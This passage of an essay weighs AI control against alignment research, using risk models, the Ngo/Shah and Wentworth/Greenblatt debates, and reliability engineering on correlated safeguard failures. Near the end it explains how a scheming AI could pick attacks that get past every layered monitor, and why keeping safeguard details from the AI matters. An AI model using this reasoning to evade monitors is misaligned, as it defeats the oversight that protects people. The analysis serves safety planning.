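Control adds 0.05 percentage points and alignment adds 0.9, which is 18 times as much.

The commenter chose these numbers so that each billion would buy the same improvement in log-odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 90 percent chance is odds of 9:1. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, and in base 2 each doubling of the odds adds one unit. Moving from 90 to 95 percent roughly doubles the odds of survival, from 9:1 to 19:1, and so does moving from 1 to 2 percent, from 1:99 to 1:49. Treating the two changes as equally expensive means assuming that the two fields are about equally neglected and tractable.

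Equal gains in log-odds raise the overall chance of survival by very different amounts here because the two chances multiply. Doubling the odds of a tiny chance almost doubles that chance, and so almost doubles the product. A 90 percent chance has little room to grow, so even if control removed the early risk completely, the overall chance of survival would rise only from 0.9 to 1 percent, a ninth of the gain from the billion spent on alignment.

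The commenter still wanted to spend billions on both. With about 8 billion people alive, reducing the risk by 0.05 percentage points saves 4 million lives in expectation, at $250 per life, without counting future generations. Control is very cost-effective by that standard, and the commenter concluded that the model is not really a case against it.

That conclusion holds if there is enough money for both. With a limited budget, if each further billion kept doubling the odds, alignment would remain the better purchase under the same model until the later risk had fallen to about 10 percent, which would take nearly ten doublings. On these numbers, Wentworth is right that the next dollar should go to alignment, though control is still well worth having, as Shlegeris argues.

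In the model, control also has no effect on the later stage, and the result is very sensitive to this assumption. If the billion spent on control also helped researchers get slightly better alignment work from early AIs, and the later risk fell from 99 to 98.9 percent, overall survival would rise to about 1.05 percent and the gain from control would be almost three times as large. Several people who answered Wentworth expect such an effect. One of them hopes to use controlled AIs to build successors that are not superintelligent but can be trusted to take over safety research, which is an easier task than aligning superintelligence directly. Hubinger calls control a "second layer of defense" that extends the period in which people can use an automated alignment researcher. This benefit shrinks as more of that researcher's output is slop.

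### How the value changes with the difficulty of alignment

A later risk of 99 percent is a pessimistic estimate, and experts' estimates differ enormously. Chris Olah, an Anthropic researcher, made a widely used five-point scale of how hard alignment might be: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P vs. NP, and impossible. Apollo is the program that put people on the Moon. P vs. NP is the famously hard question in theoretical computer science of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

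Hubinger uses the scale to explain why he remains worried even though he considers current models fairly well aligned. If developers only had to train away bad behavior that they can easily detect, the problem would be trivial or about as hard as the steam engine, and he expects they would solve it. He thinks it is still quite possible that alignment is as hard as the Apollo program, and is somewhat skeptical that it is as hard as P vs. NP. He is worried mainly because the problems solved so far were the easy versions. People can still check what models do by reading the record, and misaligned models have mostly been easy to spot, for example because their bad intentions appeared in their reasoning. Neither may hold for models more capable than their overseers.

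The marks on the scale measure different kinds of difficulty. *How hard a problem is alignment*, an essay from March 2026, gives rough estimates of the work that went into each, obtained largely from chatbots. Making steam engines safe took some 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries, and rocketry up to the end of Apollo took about 3.5 million. P vs. NP is further along the scale than Apollo, yet it had received far less work, perhaps 3,000 to 6,000 person-years. Beyond Apollo, then, problems are harder because they need a new idea, which money can't reliably buy. If alignment is about as hard as Apollo, more staff would help, but if it is more like P vs. NP, a larger budget for existing agendas might achieve almost nothing.

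The essay estimates that 3,600 to 27,000 person-years have gone into AI safety so far, and offers a guess that alignment is 10 to 20 percent done. It concludes that alignment is harder than developing the steam engine and probably easier than the Apollo program. The guess about progress matters more than the estimate of person-years and is much harder to check.

Misalignment could be catastrophic even if alignment is an easy problem. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, a January 2026 reply to Hubinger, gives the example of Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot's 1769 steam vehicle, which had no brakes and allegedly hit a wall. Cugnot survived and could have added brakes, but the developers of a superintelligence might not get a second attempt. They might also skip necessary work to beat a competitor. The essay's guess is that even if alignment is easy and today's techniques carry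 over to superintelligence, there is a 10 percent chance that misalignment causes extinction. Some commenters replied that having only one attempt is a kind of difficulty, so alignment in that case should rank as harder on Olah's scale. Others read the scale as measuring total effort. An evaluator who doesn't pick one reading may count the same danger twice.

The next table applies the two-stage model's assumptions to different levels of later risk. The early risk stays at 10 percent, and spending a billion dollars on either stage roughly doubles the odds of surviving that stage.

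| Later risk | Survival without extra spending | Gain from control | Gain from alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.9% | 0.05 points | 0.9 points |
| 50% | 45% | 2.5 points | 15 points |
| 10% | 81% | 4.5 points | 4.5 points |
| 1% | 89% | 5 points | 0.45 points |

Control becomes about a hundred times more valuable from the top row to the bottom, because more of the people it saves also survive the later risk. Alignment work is worth most in the middle rows, because doubling the odds still leaves survival very unlikely at the top, and there is little risk left to remove at the bottom. Control and alignment work are equally valuable when the later risk equals the early one, so someone who thinks the steam engine essay's 10 percent is about right should be indifferent between them, and someone more optimistic should prefer control.

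Optimism about AI risk has grown. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a program director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even assuming no further progress on alignment. If those figures were estimates of the later risk, the drop would make control about 1.7 times as valuable. But *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) says that although models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, alignment has not improved fast enough to match the higher stakes.

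*Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* rightly warns against working from the average of opinions this far apart, and the table shows how large the error can be. Suppose the later risk is equally likely to be 10 percent or 99 percent. The average is 54.5 percent, and at that level a billion dollars for alignment would add about 15 points. But the actual gain is 4.5 points if the risk is 10 percent and 0.9 if it is 99 percent, which averages 2.7. Using the average risk makes alignment look more than five times as valuable as it is, because it assumes the problem is moderately hard, which the evaluator doesn't believe.

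For control, the error comes from treating the two stages as independent. The early risk is probably higher in worlds where alignment is hard. Suppose it is 2 percent in the easy world and 18 percent in the hard one, which still averages 10 percent. Halving the early risk adds 0.9 points to overall survival in the easy world and 0.09 in the hard one, or about 0.5 on average. Multiplying the averages gives 2.3 points, again nearly five times too much. Scheming is most common in hard worlds, where surviving it helps least unless catching a schemer persuades laboratories and governments to stop before the later stage. Working through the formula separately for each level of difficulty and averaging only the results avoids both errors.

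### Diminishing returns and shares of effort

A higher gain for one agenda doesn't mean everyone should work on it, because the first few teams take the most promising projects and later teams add less.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2014, worked out what to expect from a single problem when nobody knows even roughly how hard it is. He assumes that each doubling of total effort is equally likely to solve it. If people have spent z units of effort without success, and the problem could take at most y, the chance that the next unit solves it is

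1 / (z × ln(y/z))

Suppose people have spent 10,000 person-years on alignment, and solving it could take as many as the 3.5 million that Apollo took. Another 1,000 person-years would have about a 1.6 percent chance of solving it. If the maximum were 100,000 instead, the chance would be about 4 percent. If people had already spent 100,000 without success and the maximum were 3.5 million, another 1,000 would have less than a 0.3 percent chance.

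Under this model, research has no benefit until the problem is solved, so the model fits the search for a complete solution better than it fits a partial agenda. In a companion essay, Cotton-Barratt argues that total benefit also grows roughly with the logarithm of effort in a field with many separate problems whose difficulties range over several orders of magnitude. Going from 50 researchers to 100 would then achieve about as much as going from 500 to 1,000. This rule may fail when a field is very young or nearly finished, or when one discovery matters far more than all the others, as it would if a single breakthrough solved alignment.

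If returns are logarithmic, a field should divide its effort in proportion to the value of doubling the work on each part. Control should then get Shlegeris's 20 percent if doubling it would be worth a quarter as much as doubling all other safety research combined. He and Wentworth could argue about that comparison directly.

Two other attempts to estimate a share reached very different answers. In *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control*, Mark Xu argues that people should move between alignment and control until one more researcher would lower the risk equally in either field, a rule that holds for any kind of diminishing returns. He guessed that this would happen near an even split among his readers, mainly because control seemed so tractable and neglected. Control researchers can borrow from existing work on spies and dishonest employees, and they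 can test a defense without first defining deception.

In *I think alignment work is more promising than control work* (mid-2026), Alec Harris favors about eight people on alignment for every one on control. He estimates that 20–25 percent of the technical safety community now works on alignment and 5–6 percent on control, a ratio of around four to one. He thinks alignment would be about four times as valuable as control if the two fields were equally large. With logarithmic returns, that alone would justify the present ratio. He doubles the ratio because he expects control to run out of good ideas about twice as fast.

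The factor of four comes mainly from what Harris calls the control window, the range of capability in which AIs could take over without control research but not with it. He expects this window to be narrow, because an AI able to take over the world is already very capable and would work hard to defeat any safeguard. Alignment researchers have to deal with training algorithms and data, which he thinks also become harder to manage, but more slowly than an intelligent opponent does.

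Commenters challenged both parts of this. One argued that the window opens earlier than Harris says, because an AI too weak to take over could still sabotage the research meant to align its successors. Another thought that training works against alignment more than against control. Training pushes a model toward whatever its developers measure, including ways of satisfying the measure without being aligned, whereas developers can keep the tools of control out of training. One commenter preferred three or four to one, and another two or three to one. These are guesses too, but the disagreement is now within a factor of four, much smaller than the disagreement about the later risk.

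The right ratio also depends on who is choosing. One commenter pointed out that AI companies already fund a lot of alignment work, for commercial as well as safety reasons, which lowers the value of adding to it from outside. Harris agreed that he had left this out. If company researchers worked at sixteen to one and outside researchers were equally numerous and productive, the outsiders would need a ratio of only about five to one for the whole field to reach eight to one. By the same reasoning, a foundation that thinks control is below its proper share of the field should fund control alone until the field reaches that share, rather than copy the ideal ratio in its own grants.

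## Testing whether the work would still matter in a full solution

Dividing effort according to expected returns makes sense only if small advances add up. If they do, a team that improves a monitor has contributed something, whatever other researchers discover. But if safety depends on an unsolved central problem, a partial result may be useful only if it fits the eventual solution, and nobody knows yet what that will look like.

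### Planning part of a route before anyone has chosen it

John Wentworth, the critic of control research, made this argument in February 2025 with a story about a road trip. Seven friends have to plan a drive from San Francisco to a hotel in Los Angeles without online maps. Alice works on the main question, which highway to take, and eventually chooses Interstate 5, which runs inland. Meanwhile, the others try to help.

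One friend plans the stretch between Monterey and San Luis Obispo, and another finds a gas station in Paso Robles, near the coast. A third plans from San Francisco, heading south wherever possible, and a fourth works backward from the hotel, heading north wherever possible. All this work turns out to be useless because the best route is Interstate 5, which goes nowhere near those towns, and the quickest way to reach it starts with driving east.

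Two of Alice's friends do help. One buys snacks, which are useful on any route. The other notices that the mountains north of Los Angeles have only two easy crossings, one on Interstate 5 and one by the coast, and plans a route to the hotel from each. Alice can use part of that plan whichever highway she picks.

Wentworth concludes that anyone working on a smaller problem has to produce an answer that works with whatever Alice decides. Alice's central contribution doesn't have to meet the same requirement, because if her choice makes the smaller problems harder, the friends can easily solve them again. Wentworth had alignment in mind, and he thinks research that fails the requirement is usually worth nothing.

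A tool that reads a model's chain of thought would no longer be useful if later models stop writing their reasoning down. A better way of measuring whether a monitor catches sabotage is more likely to still matter, since developers would want it for almost any monitor. One commenter thought that measurement tools generalize especially well, and doubted that anyone could have guessed how much a better magnifying glass would help medicine.

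### Fields in which small gains multiply

Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI control, replied that many fields have no single central problem. They progress through small improvements to many components, and because the components are mostly independent, the gains multiply. His examples include medicine, mechanical engineering, computer chess and the development of today's AI systems.

If ten teams each make a different part of a system 7 percent better and the effects multiply, the whole becomes almost twice as good, since 1.07^10 is about 1.97. The teams don't need to know what the others are doing. If someone later replaces one part and its improvement is lost, the other nine still leave the system about 84 percent better than it was originally.

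Wentworth answered that these fields look this way because somebody has already solved their central problems, leaving only small improvements. A mechanical engineer who had moved into AI governance partly agreed. When designing something new, such as a surgical robot, the engineer had found that the main difficulty was usually working out the requirements, and that even the best design was wrong if the requirements were wrong. The engineer also thought that one or two large obstacles tend to hold back robotics as a whole for some years. Gearboxes were once such an obstacle, until they became good enough that only minor refinements remained. If alignment is like that, small advances can add up in one part of the field while another part is stuck.

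Greenblatt accepted that a change of paradigm, or a field's basic approach, can make much of its earlier work obsolete. He doubted that AI safety needs such a change before AI systems take over the research from people. Those systems might be scaled-up versions of current ones, and people might judge whether to trust them without first knowing how to align superintelligence. He guessed that careful, laborious use of methods from the current paradigm could bring the risk of handing over to superintelligence down to perhaps 25 percent or lower.

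Wentworth considered it obvious that the paradigm will change before superintelligence. He also thought that people must understand which results will survive the change before they hand anything over, because otherwise they could not recognize slop. By the end, Greenblatt agreed that the most extreme future AIs will probably not use machine learning at all, and Wentworth agreed that a developer could try to reach superintelligence with present methods, though he thought it very unlikely that anyone would.

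The answer therefore depends largely on which systems a full solution has to align. A commenter on *PSA*, a 2026 post observing that few people work directly on aligning superintelligence, distinguishes methods meant for AI of any capability from methods meant for the earliest superintelligent systems. The commenter thinks that aligning the earliest ones is easier and may be enough, if those systems then have time to work out how to align their successors. Present work is much more likely to remain useful for the earliest superintelligent systems than for all later ones. Even so, Greenblatt's 25 percent would be far from sufficient, although it would be an enormous improvement for someone who starts out expecting near-certain catastrophe.

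Another reply to the post calls it "a huge mistake" to conclude that incremental progress doesn't help. Its author expects techniques for supervising models, and a better scientific understanding of how training generalizes, to remain important as AI becomes more powerful. But he or she also sees a real chance that incremental methods will fail during very rapid progress, and thinks that most machine learning researchers and policymakers undervalue more foundational work. A skeptic in the discussion suggested that incremental methods might fail because people who want to align current systems will naturally choose the easiest methods, many of which are easy because the model is weak. An evaluator can check a particular method for this problem by asking whether it would still work when the model knows more than its overseer.

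### Betting on a probable route

A result can be worth pursuing even if it wouldn't be useful in every future. One reader of the road-trip story imagined being 65 percent confident that Alice would choose Interstate 5. It could then make sense to plan for that highway, keep track of what Alice was doing, and switch plans if she changed her mind.

Suppose specialized work helps only if people take one particular route, while general work helps on every route. If there is a 65 percent chance that people take that route, the specialized work is the better bet if it would be more than about 1.5 times as valuable as the general work on that route. If the chance is 5 percent, it would have to be more than 20 times as valuable.

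Wentworth agreed that the bet is sound for anyone who knows enough to give a figure like 65 percent. He said the hard case is when nobody can even list the possible routes. Agendas for early transformative AI are often closer to the first case, since those systems may well resemble current ones. For superintelligence, a figure that high would be hard to defend for any one method.

Whether work passes this test may also depend on what counts as useful. Two commenters tried to agree on how general a result has to be to justify a person's time. One wanted to estimate the chance that the result becomes part of the final solution. The other preferred to estimate the chance that later research uses it, and suggested a minimum of about 20 percent for that, or 1 percent for becoming part of the solution. The minimums are far apart because a result can help researchers find the solution without being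 part of it.

Someone else argued that a field can reasonably support many projects that each probably won't matter, since people can't tell in advance which ones will. Wentworth replied that people often can tell, and that the argument makes it too easy to believe all research is valuable. The argument for supporting many projects is strongest when they depend on different routes. If 50 projects each have an independent 5 percent chance of mattering, there is a 92 percent chance that at least one will. If all 50 depend on the same route, and that route has a 5 percent chance of working, the chance that any of them matters is at most 5 percent.

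Another, much later comment pointed out that the story leaves out two useful roles. A "Time Buyer" holds off disaster until Alice has an answer, and a "Trip Canceler" persuades everyone to postpone the drive or give it up. Their work doesn't have to fit Alice's route, which is an important exception for partial agendas. For example, a monitor that prevents sabotage for three years has done some good even if nobody uses it after that.

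### Work that more people can't speed up

The value of that extra time depends on whether more researchers could have done the same job faster. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for theoretical work on alignment, offers a simple model. Suppose alignment takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time. The other 100 form four pieces of 25 years each, and adding staff can't speed up any of them, because each step within a piece depends on the one before.

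If everyone works efficiently, four people can take the long pieces while the rest share the short ones. The time needed then depends on the number of researchers.

| Researchers | Short pieces finished after | Everything finished after |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 years | 50 years |
| 40 | 25 years | 25 years |
| 94 | 10 years | 25 years |
| 184 | 5 years | 25 years |

Going from 20 to 40 people halves the time, and hiring more after that doesn't shorten it further. Real fields are less efficient. Soares thinks that doing the short pieces in ten years would more realistically take 1,800 people, of whom a tenth do the job correctly half the time. That changes how many people the field can use, but the long pieces still take 25 years.

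Soares expects work to be easier to divide the closer it is to observing how current systems behave, because many people can make observations at once. Work that needs a new theory or better concepts has to happen more nearly in sequence. Many partial agendas are mostly observation and engineering. If Soares is right, a funder who keeps adding people to them may soon be paying to finish that part sooner when the rest of the work was not waiting on it.

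This result comes from the 25-year length of the longest piece and hardly depends on the share of the work that is serial. If there were only one long piece and the other 975 person-years could proceed in parallel, the job would still take 25 years. If the same 100 serial person-years came in five-year pieces instead, 200 people could finish everything in five years.

Soares chose 25 years as an illustration. To support the idea of a long sequence, he cites general relativity and fields of mathematics that had to wait for a new generation to replace slightly wrong concepts. These examples make a long sequence plausible, but they don't show how many steps alignment needs. AI might also shorten the sequence. To fit 25 years of sequential work into five, AI systems would have to make the work five times as fast, and people would have to be able to tell whether the resulting concepts were sound.

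The model also assumes that research has no value until every piece is finished. This suits a complete solution, but a partial agenda may lower risk along the way, and it may delay dangerous AI. If dangerous AI is 23 years away, hiring more people for the short pieces won't finish the work in time, but a two-year delay will allow it to be finished if the long pieces have already begun. On Soares's assumptions, safeguards that allow slower AI development can therefore be worth more than the protection they provide directly, provided that someone uses the extra time for the work that can't be hurried. Soares used the model mainly to criticize safety researchers whose work makes AI arrive sooner.

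### Engineering, science and luck

Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, fears that too few people are doing that slower work. He said so in a December 2025 comment on the essay about pragmatic interpretability by Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and their colleagues, where he was skeptical of choosing research by its theory of change. He wrote that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would affect the world, especially before they had the theories.

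He thought many researchers in the rest of the field had a "marginalist" mindset, and that much of their work did not even aspire to solve misalignment. His examples included evaluations of dangerous capabilities, forecasts, alarming demonstrations, safety cases and legislation. It seemed to him that everyone had given up, and that most of the field was in effect trying to write a persuasive memo for politicians.

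Rohin Shah objected that some people believe such approaches can reduce risk substantially. He thinks the "vast, vast majority" of progress in the world happens this way, so anyone who believes it could work for AI should lean toward it. Nanda said this was basically his view. He doesn't expect anything to "solve" alignment but thinks modest approaches can greatly reduce risk. He added that a change of paradigm might achieve more, or might waste a lot of time.

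Shah also said that chain-of-thought monitoring, AI control and several other methods could each be what prevents a catastrophe. They could therefore "solve misalignment", though perhaps no one could recognize this beforehand.

Ngo answered that "marginalist" had probably been the wrong word, because he had used it for two different things. He now distinguished three kinds of work:

- Some people no longer try to make models more aligned, and work mainly toward political outcomes.
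- Engineering-type work tries to make models more aligned by finding what works.
- Science-type work tries to do so in a way that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and whose success people could recognize in advance.

He put his own examples in the political group and almost all of Shah's under engineering. He had already distinguished engineering from science in *Defining alignment research* (2024), where he wrote that engineering mainly aims to make things work and science mainly aims to understand how they work.

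A topic doesn't determine which kind of work someone is doing. Ngo thought that most of the methods Shah listed could have a scientific version. He said that research to stop models from behaving differently during tests might become part of a process for correcting models, or might drift toward producing evidence for politicians and company leaders. He thought pragmatic interpretability was nominally engineering and risked the same drift, but was still much more principled than the work he had listed at first.

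Shah kept his position, and noted that "engineering" in this sense includes much of what most people call science. Ngo claimed that work has to aim at something principled to be *robustly* positive, but denied believing that everyone will die unless researchers understand intelligence from first principles. He made exceptions for interpretability that studies a model's mechanisms and for agent foundations (the mathematical study of goal-directed agents), but was unsure whether most other safety work was helping, harming or making no difference. He thought engineering might reduce the risk, but regarded that as getting lucky.

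Shah thought the standard of accepting only robustly positive projects was too demanding. He would give any community within AI safety, including the scientific ones, at least a 10 percent chance of making things worse, but he still expects engineering to reduce risk substantially on average. A project with a 10 percent chance of adding one point of risk and a 90 percent chance of removing one point removes 0.8 points in expectation, yet someone applying this standard would reject it.

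Shah was also surprised that Ngo put the chance of catastrophe below 50 percent. In complex situations, Shah expects the chance of success to follow an S-shaped curve, nearly flat when things are almost hopeless or almost safe, and steep in between. Someone who thinks the outcome is still open should therefore expect many modest improvements to help. Shah allowed that this might not hold if there is a 70 percent chance that things are almost certainly fine and a 30 percent chance that they are almost certainly doomed, or if people can't tell which changes are improvements. Ngo's uncertainty about evaluations and governance fits the second exception quite well.

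Ngo later said "given up" had been imprecise too. He had meant giving up on the most fundamental parts of the problem. He thought he and Shah had each been arguing against an extreme version of the other's view. When the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objected to being listed as a marginalist, Ngo told him he regretted the word.

Both men have some historical support. In the discussion under *PSA*, one commenter argued that theory contributed most to making aircraft hard to detect by radar, since calculated shapes reduced the radar signature a thousandfold or more and special materials about tenfold. Another pointed to early nuclear reactors, whose builders needed measurements that they couldn't derive from first principles. But engineers in both cases could survive a failed test. Shah's generalization about progress comes largely from fields where that was true, and it may hold much better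 for early transformative AI than for superintelligence.

Shah admits that people might not be able to recognize success in advance. That matters more to a laboratory that has to show its next system is safe than to a funder, so Ngo's preference for results that people can recognize in advance counts for more in the laboratory's decision than in the funder's.

By August 2026 Ngo had become more critical. In *What just happened?* he gives up "alignment research" as a rallying cry and compares many arguments about marginal impact to an investor's promise to ride a stock market bubble and sell just before it bursts. He writes that such arguments can be right in principle, but that it is very easy to fool oneself because other people's decisions are so entangled with one's own. He favors research that would reward deep investigation over shallower work that mainly seems helpful at the margin.

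### Listing the futures in which people would use the result

Ngo's warning is a reason to write the argument down in a form that makes self-deception harder. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, offers a suitable structure. Like the earlier calculation by level of difficulty, it weighs each version of the alignment problem separately. He warns that being safe in every possible version may be very hard and is not necessarily the best target for additional effort. But he is also disturbed by how many approaches amount to a plan to die if the problem is hard.

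An evaluator can do the same for a research result by listing the futures that would affect its usefulness, giving each a probability, and estimating how much the result would help in each. The next table compares two hypothetical projects that cost the same. One builds a monitor that reads AI agents' reasoning, and the other builds a varied set of sabotage attempts for testing any monitor. The scores, from 0 to 10, are for total benefit, including any protection a method provides before it becomes obsolete.

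| Before AI takes over most research | Probability | Reasoning monitor | Sabotage tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents go on reasoning in readable text | 30% | 10 | 4 |
| Similar agents stop doing so | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| A different kind of AI replaces them | 20% | 0 | 1 |
| Expected score | | 3.5 | 3.4 |

The projects score almost the same, but for different reasons. The monitor gets most of its score from one future. If the chance of that future falls to 20 percent and the chance of the second rises to 60, the monitor's score drops to 2.6. If the change goes the other way, it rises to 4.4. The tests score 3.4 in both cases. Better evidence about how long readable reasoning will last would therefore determine which project scores higher, while further evidence about a new kind of AI would make little difference.

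An evaluator can use these scores to help estimate the "fraction removed" in the earlier formula for marginal contribution. The scores should then exclude adoption and work by others, because the formula already counts them.

Ngo observes that people can easily justify a favored project by focusing on whichever future suits it. A funder can make this harder by using the same list of futures for all applicants and having someone outside the projects set the probabilities. The probabilities must add up to 100 percent, so an applicant who wants more weight on one future has to say which others are less likely. The list should include an entry for futures nobody has thought of. Giving a project a score above zero on that entry requires a reason, such as that the work would be useful whichever approach to alignment succeeds.

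Futures that end differently can share an intermediate goal, which Carlsmith calls a "waystation". His examples include a global pause in development, a large advance in interpretability, and safe access to AI systems that do alignment research. Like the mountain crossings in Wentworth's story, waystations may lie on many routes. Carlsmith adds that it should be clear why a good waystation makes the rest of the path much easier, so a project gets little credit for reaching one that doesn't.

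Work can also become obsolete when the field's concepts change. Ngo (2026), in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, argues that several of the field's standard ideas, including scheming and the division between misuse and misalignment, are too vague or confused to support clear thinking about advanced AI. If he is right, later researchers may have little use for a study that only counts how many models are "schemers", but they could still use a record of what each model did, under what conditions, and which safeguards stopped it.

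Finally, the evaluator should suppose that everyone abandons the project's approach and ask what they would still have learned from it. Nanda's team gave up on fully reverse-engineering neural networks, but came away from the attempt thinking that networks seem to have some clear structure that explains the main features of their behavior, along with a long tail of messy rules on which researchers have made little progress. This picture of how far understanding can go is useful even to someone who never tries to reverse-engineer a whole network.

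Foundational research also has to pass this check. In the comments on *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment*, the first post in his 2026 series, Ngo praises MIRI's early plan for failing gracefully, because it began with a theory of agents that would have changed how people saw every later step. But an early contributor to that field wrote in the same discussion that the field has little connection to the AIs companies are building now, and called it "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy".

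The lesson should be specific enough that the evaluator can name someone who would act on it. "We will understand monitoring better" is too vague, because it would be true of almost any outcome. A security team could act on "If the monitor misses more than half of the attacks that agents plan silently, laboratories should stop counting it as protection against those agents," even if the team then chose a different safeguard.

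## Counting the overlap with other safeguards

A laboratory with one good monitor gains little from a second one that misses the same attacks. The value of a safeguard depends on the others in use, so its own test results can't settle how much it adds. If harm occurs only when every safeguard fails, then

risk removed by a new safeguard = P(all the others fail) × P(the new one holds, given that they have failed)

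The second factor is the "fraction removed" in the earlier formula for marginal contribution. P(threat) in that formula already includes the failure of all other safeguards. Suppose a monitor catches 90 percent of attacks in tests, but only 20 percent of the attacks that get past a laboratory's existing safeguards. An evaluator who uses 90 percent as the fraction removed makes the project look four and a half times as valuable as it is.

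Valuing each safeguard by what it adds to the others can mislead a funder who looks at one project at a time. If two monitors are identical, removing either one changes nothing while the other is in place, so each has a marginal value of zero. A funder who judged them separately might cut both and lose all the protection. It is safer to value heavily overlapping safeguards as a group before deciding how many to keep.

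### Ten layers, independent or not

In the Swiss cheese model, the protection that several safeguards give depends on how often they all fail at once. Dung and Mai illustrate the two extremes with an example. A single technique that fails 1 percent of the time leaves a 1 percent chance of disaster. Ten techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time, independently, all fail together once in ten billion times. But if the ten techniques always fail under the same conditions, they fail together 10 percent of the time, and the laboratory would face a tenth of that risk with the single better technique.

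Real safeguards are somewhere between these extremes. Reliability engineers often describe the middle ground with a common-cause model, also called the beta-factor model. The NRC, which regulates nuclear power in the United States, covers it in a handbook on risk assessment. A simple version for n equally reliable safeguards is

P = βp + ((1 − β)p)^n

Here p is the chance that a given safeguard fails, and β is the share of those failures whose cause defeats all the safeguards at once. The first term is the chance of such a shared failure, and the second is the chance that every safeguard fails for its own reasons. With p = 0.1, β = 0.1 and three safeguards, the result is 0.01 + 0.0007, or about 1.1 percent, compared with 0.1 percent if the safeguards failed independently.

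| Safeguards | Independent | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.1% | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 5.0% |

Adding safeguards can't bring the risk below βp, which is 1 percent when β is 0.1. After the first two or three safeguards, reducing the shared cause usually lowers the risk much more than adding another safeguard. For example, if a laboratory has three safeguards and β is 0.1, adding a fourth would lower the risk by about 0.07 percentage points, while halving β would lower it by about 0.49.

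To reduce β, engineers need to know where it comes from. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), a study of digital control systems in nuclear plants, distinguishes the cause of a failure from the coupling factor that lets the cause affect several components. If a laboratory builds every monitor on the same base model, a flaw in that model is a cause, and the shared use of the model is the coupling factor. Even if the laboratory can't find the flaw, it can build some of its monitors without that model.

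Safeguards built on different base models may still fail together. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) applies the beta-factor model to three AI agents that answer the same question and then vote. It points out that agents built on different models typically still share a prompt template, a source of evidence and much of their training data. The component that counts the votes can also fail, and adding agents cannot bring the system's failure rate below that component's. Similarly, three monitors that all send their alerts to one overworked engineer would be limited by how often that engineer misses an alert.

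The floor matters for plans discussed earlier because one blind spot could undermine all of Bowman's parallel audits, and a false assumption could rule out several of Dickens's alternative branches. Societal resilience is outside the AI model, so it may share fewer causes of failure with the other safeguards.

### Independence has to be shown

Software engineers long hoped that versions of a program written by separate teams would fail independently. The versions would run side by side, and the system would use the majority answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently.

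Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to determine from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and every program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further tests and compared their output with that of a thoroughly tested reference program.

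Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave correct results on more than 99.9 percent of tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, and on two tests eight programs failed at once. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, only about 130 tests would have had multiple failures. The result was about 100 standard deviations from what independence predicts, so chance can't explain it.

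About half of the 45 faults occurred in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Students at different universities made the same mistakes and gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest.

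Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. This alone can make safeguards' failures correlate, even if the safeguards have nothing else in common. Suppose a fifth of attacks are hard to detect, and each of two safeguards independently misses half of the hard attacks and none of the easy ones. Each safeguard misses 10 percent of all attacks. Together they miss 5 percent, which is five times the 1 percent we would expect if their failures were independent across all attacks.

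Unlike a common cause, shared difficulty sets no lower limit on the joint miss rate as safeguards are added. In this example, each safeguard has an even chance of catching a hard attack, so a third safeguard of the same kind would cut the joint miss rate to 2.5 percent, and a total of ten would cut it to about 0.02 percent. An evaluator who sees two safeguards failing together therefore needs to find out whether some attacks are hard or impossible for both to catch.

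The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson say that the result may not extend to other programs and does not show that the method is useless. Some of the method's supporters still attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses them of making inaccurate statements about it. Separate development is weak evidence that AI safeguards are independent, because the students worked separately and their programs still failed on the same inputs.

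Testing can't fill this gap when the claimed failure rate is extremely low. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at very high levels of reliability, and that informal arguments for independence are too weak to replace experiments. To show with 95 percent confidence that ten safeguards fail together no more than once in ten billion attempts, a laboratory would need about 30 billion attempts without a joint failure. Any safety case that relies on such a number therefore relies on assuming that the safeguards fail independently.

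### What a deliberate adversary changes

Knight and Leveson used random inputs, but a scheming AI, or a person trying to misuse an AI, chooses the inputs. Suppose two safeguards each miss 10 percent of possible attacks, and 1 percent of possible attacks get past both. The pair stops 99 percent of random attacks, but an adversary who knows which attacks both safeguards miss succeeds every time.

An adversary that doesn't know which attempts will get past all the safeguards has to try different ones. With unlimited attempts, it will need about 100 on average. If the laboratory stops the system and investigates after the first attempt it catches, the adversary has only a 1 percent chance of success. The protection from layering therefore depends on keeping the details of the safeguards from the AI and on how the laboratory responds to an alarm. A laboratory that blocks the attempt but lets the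 system continue loses much of the benefit.

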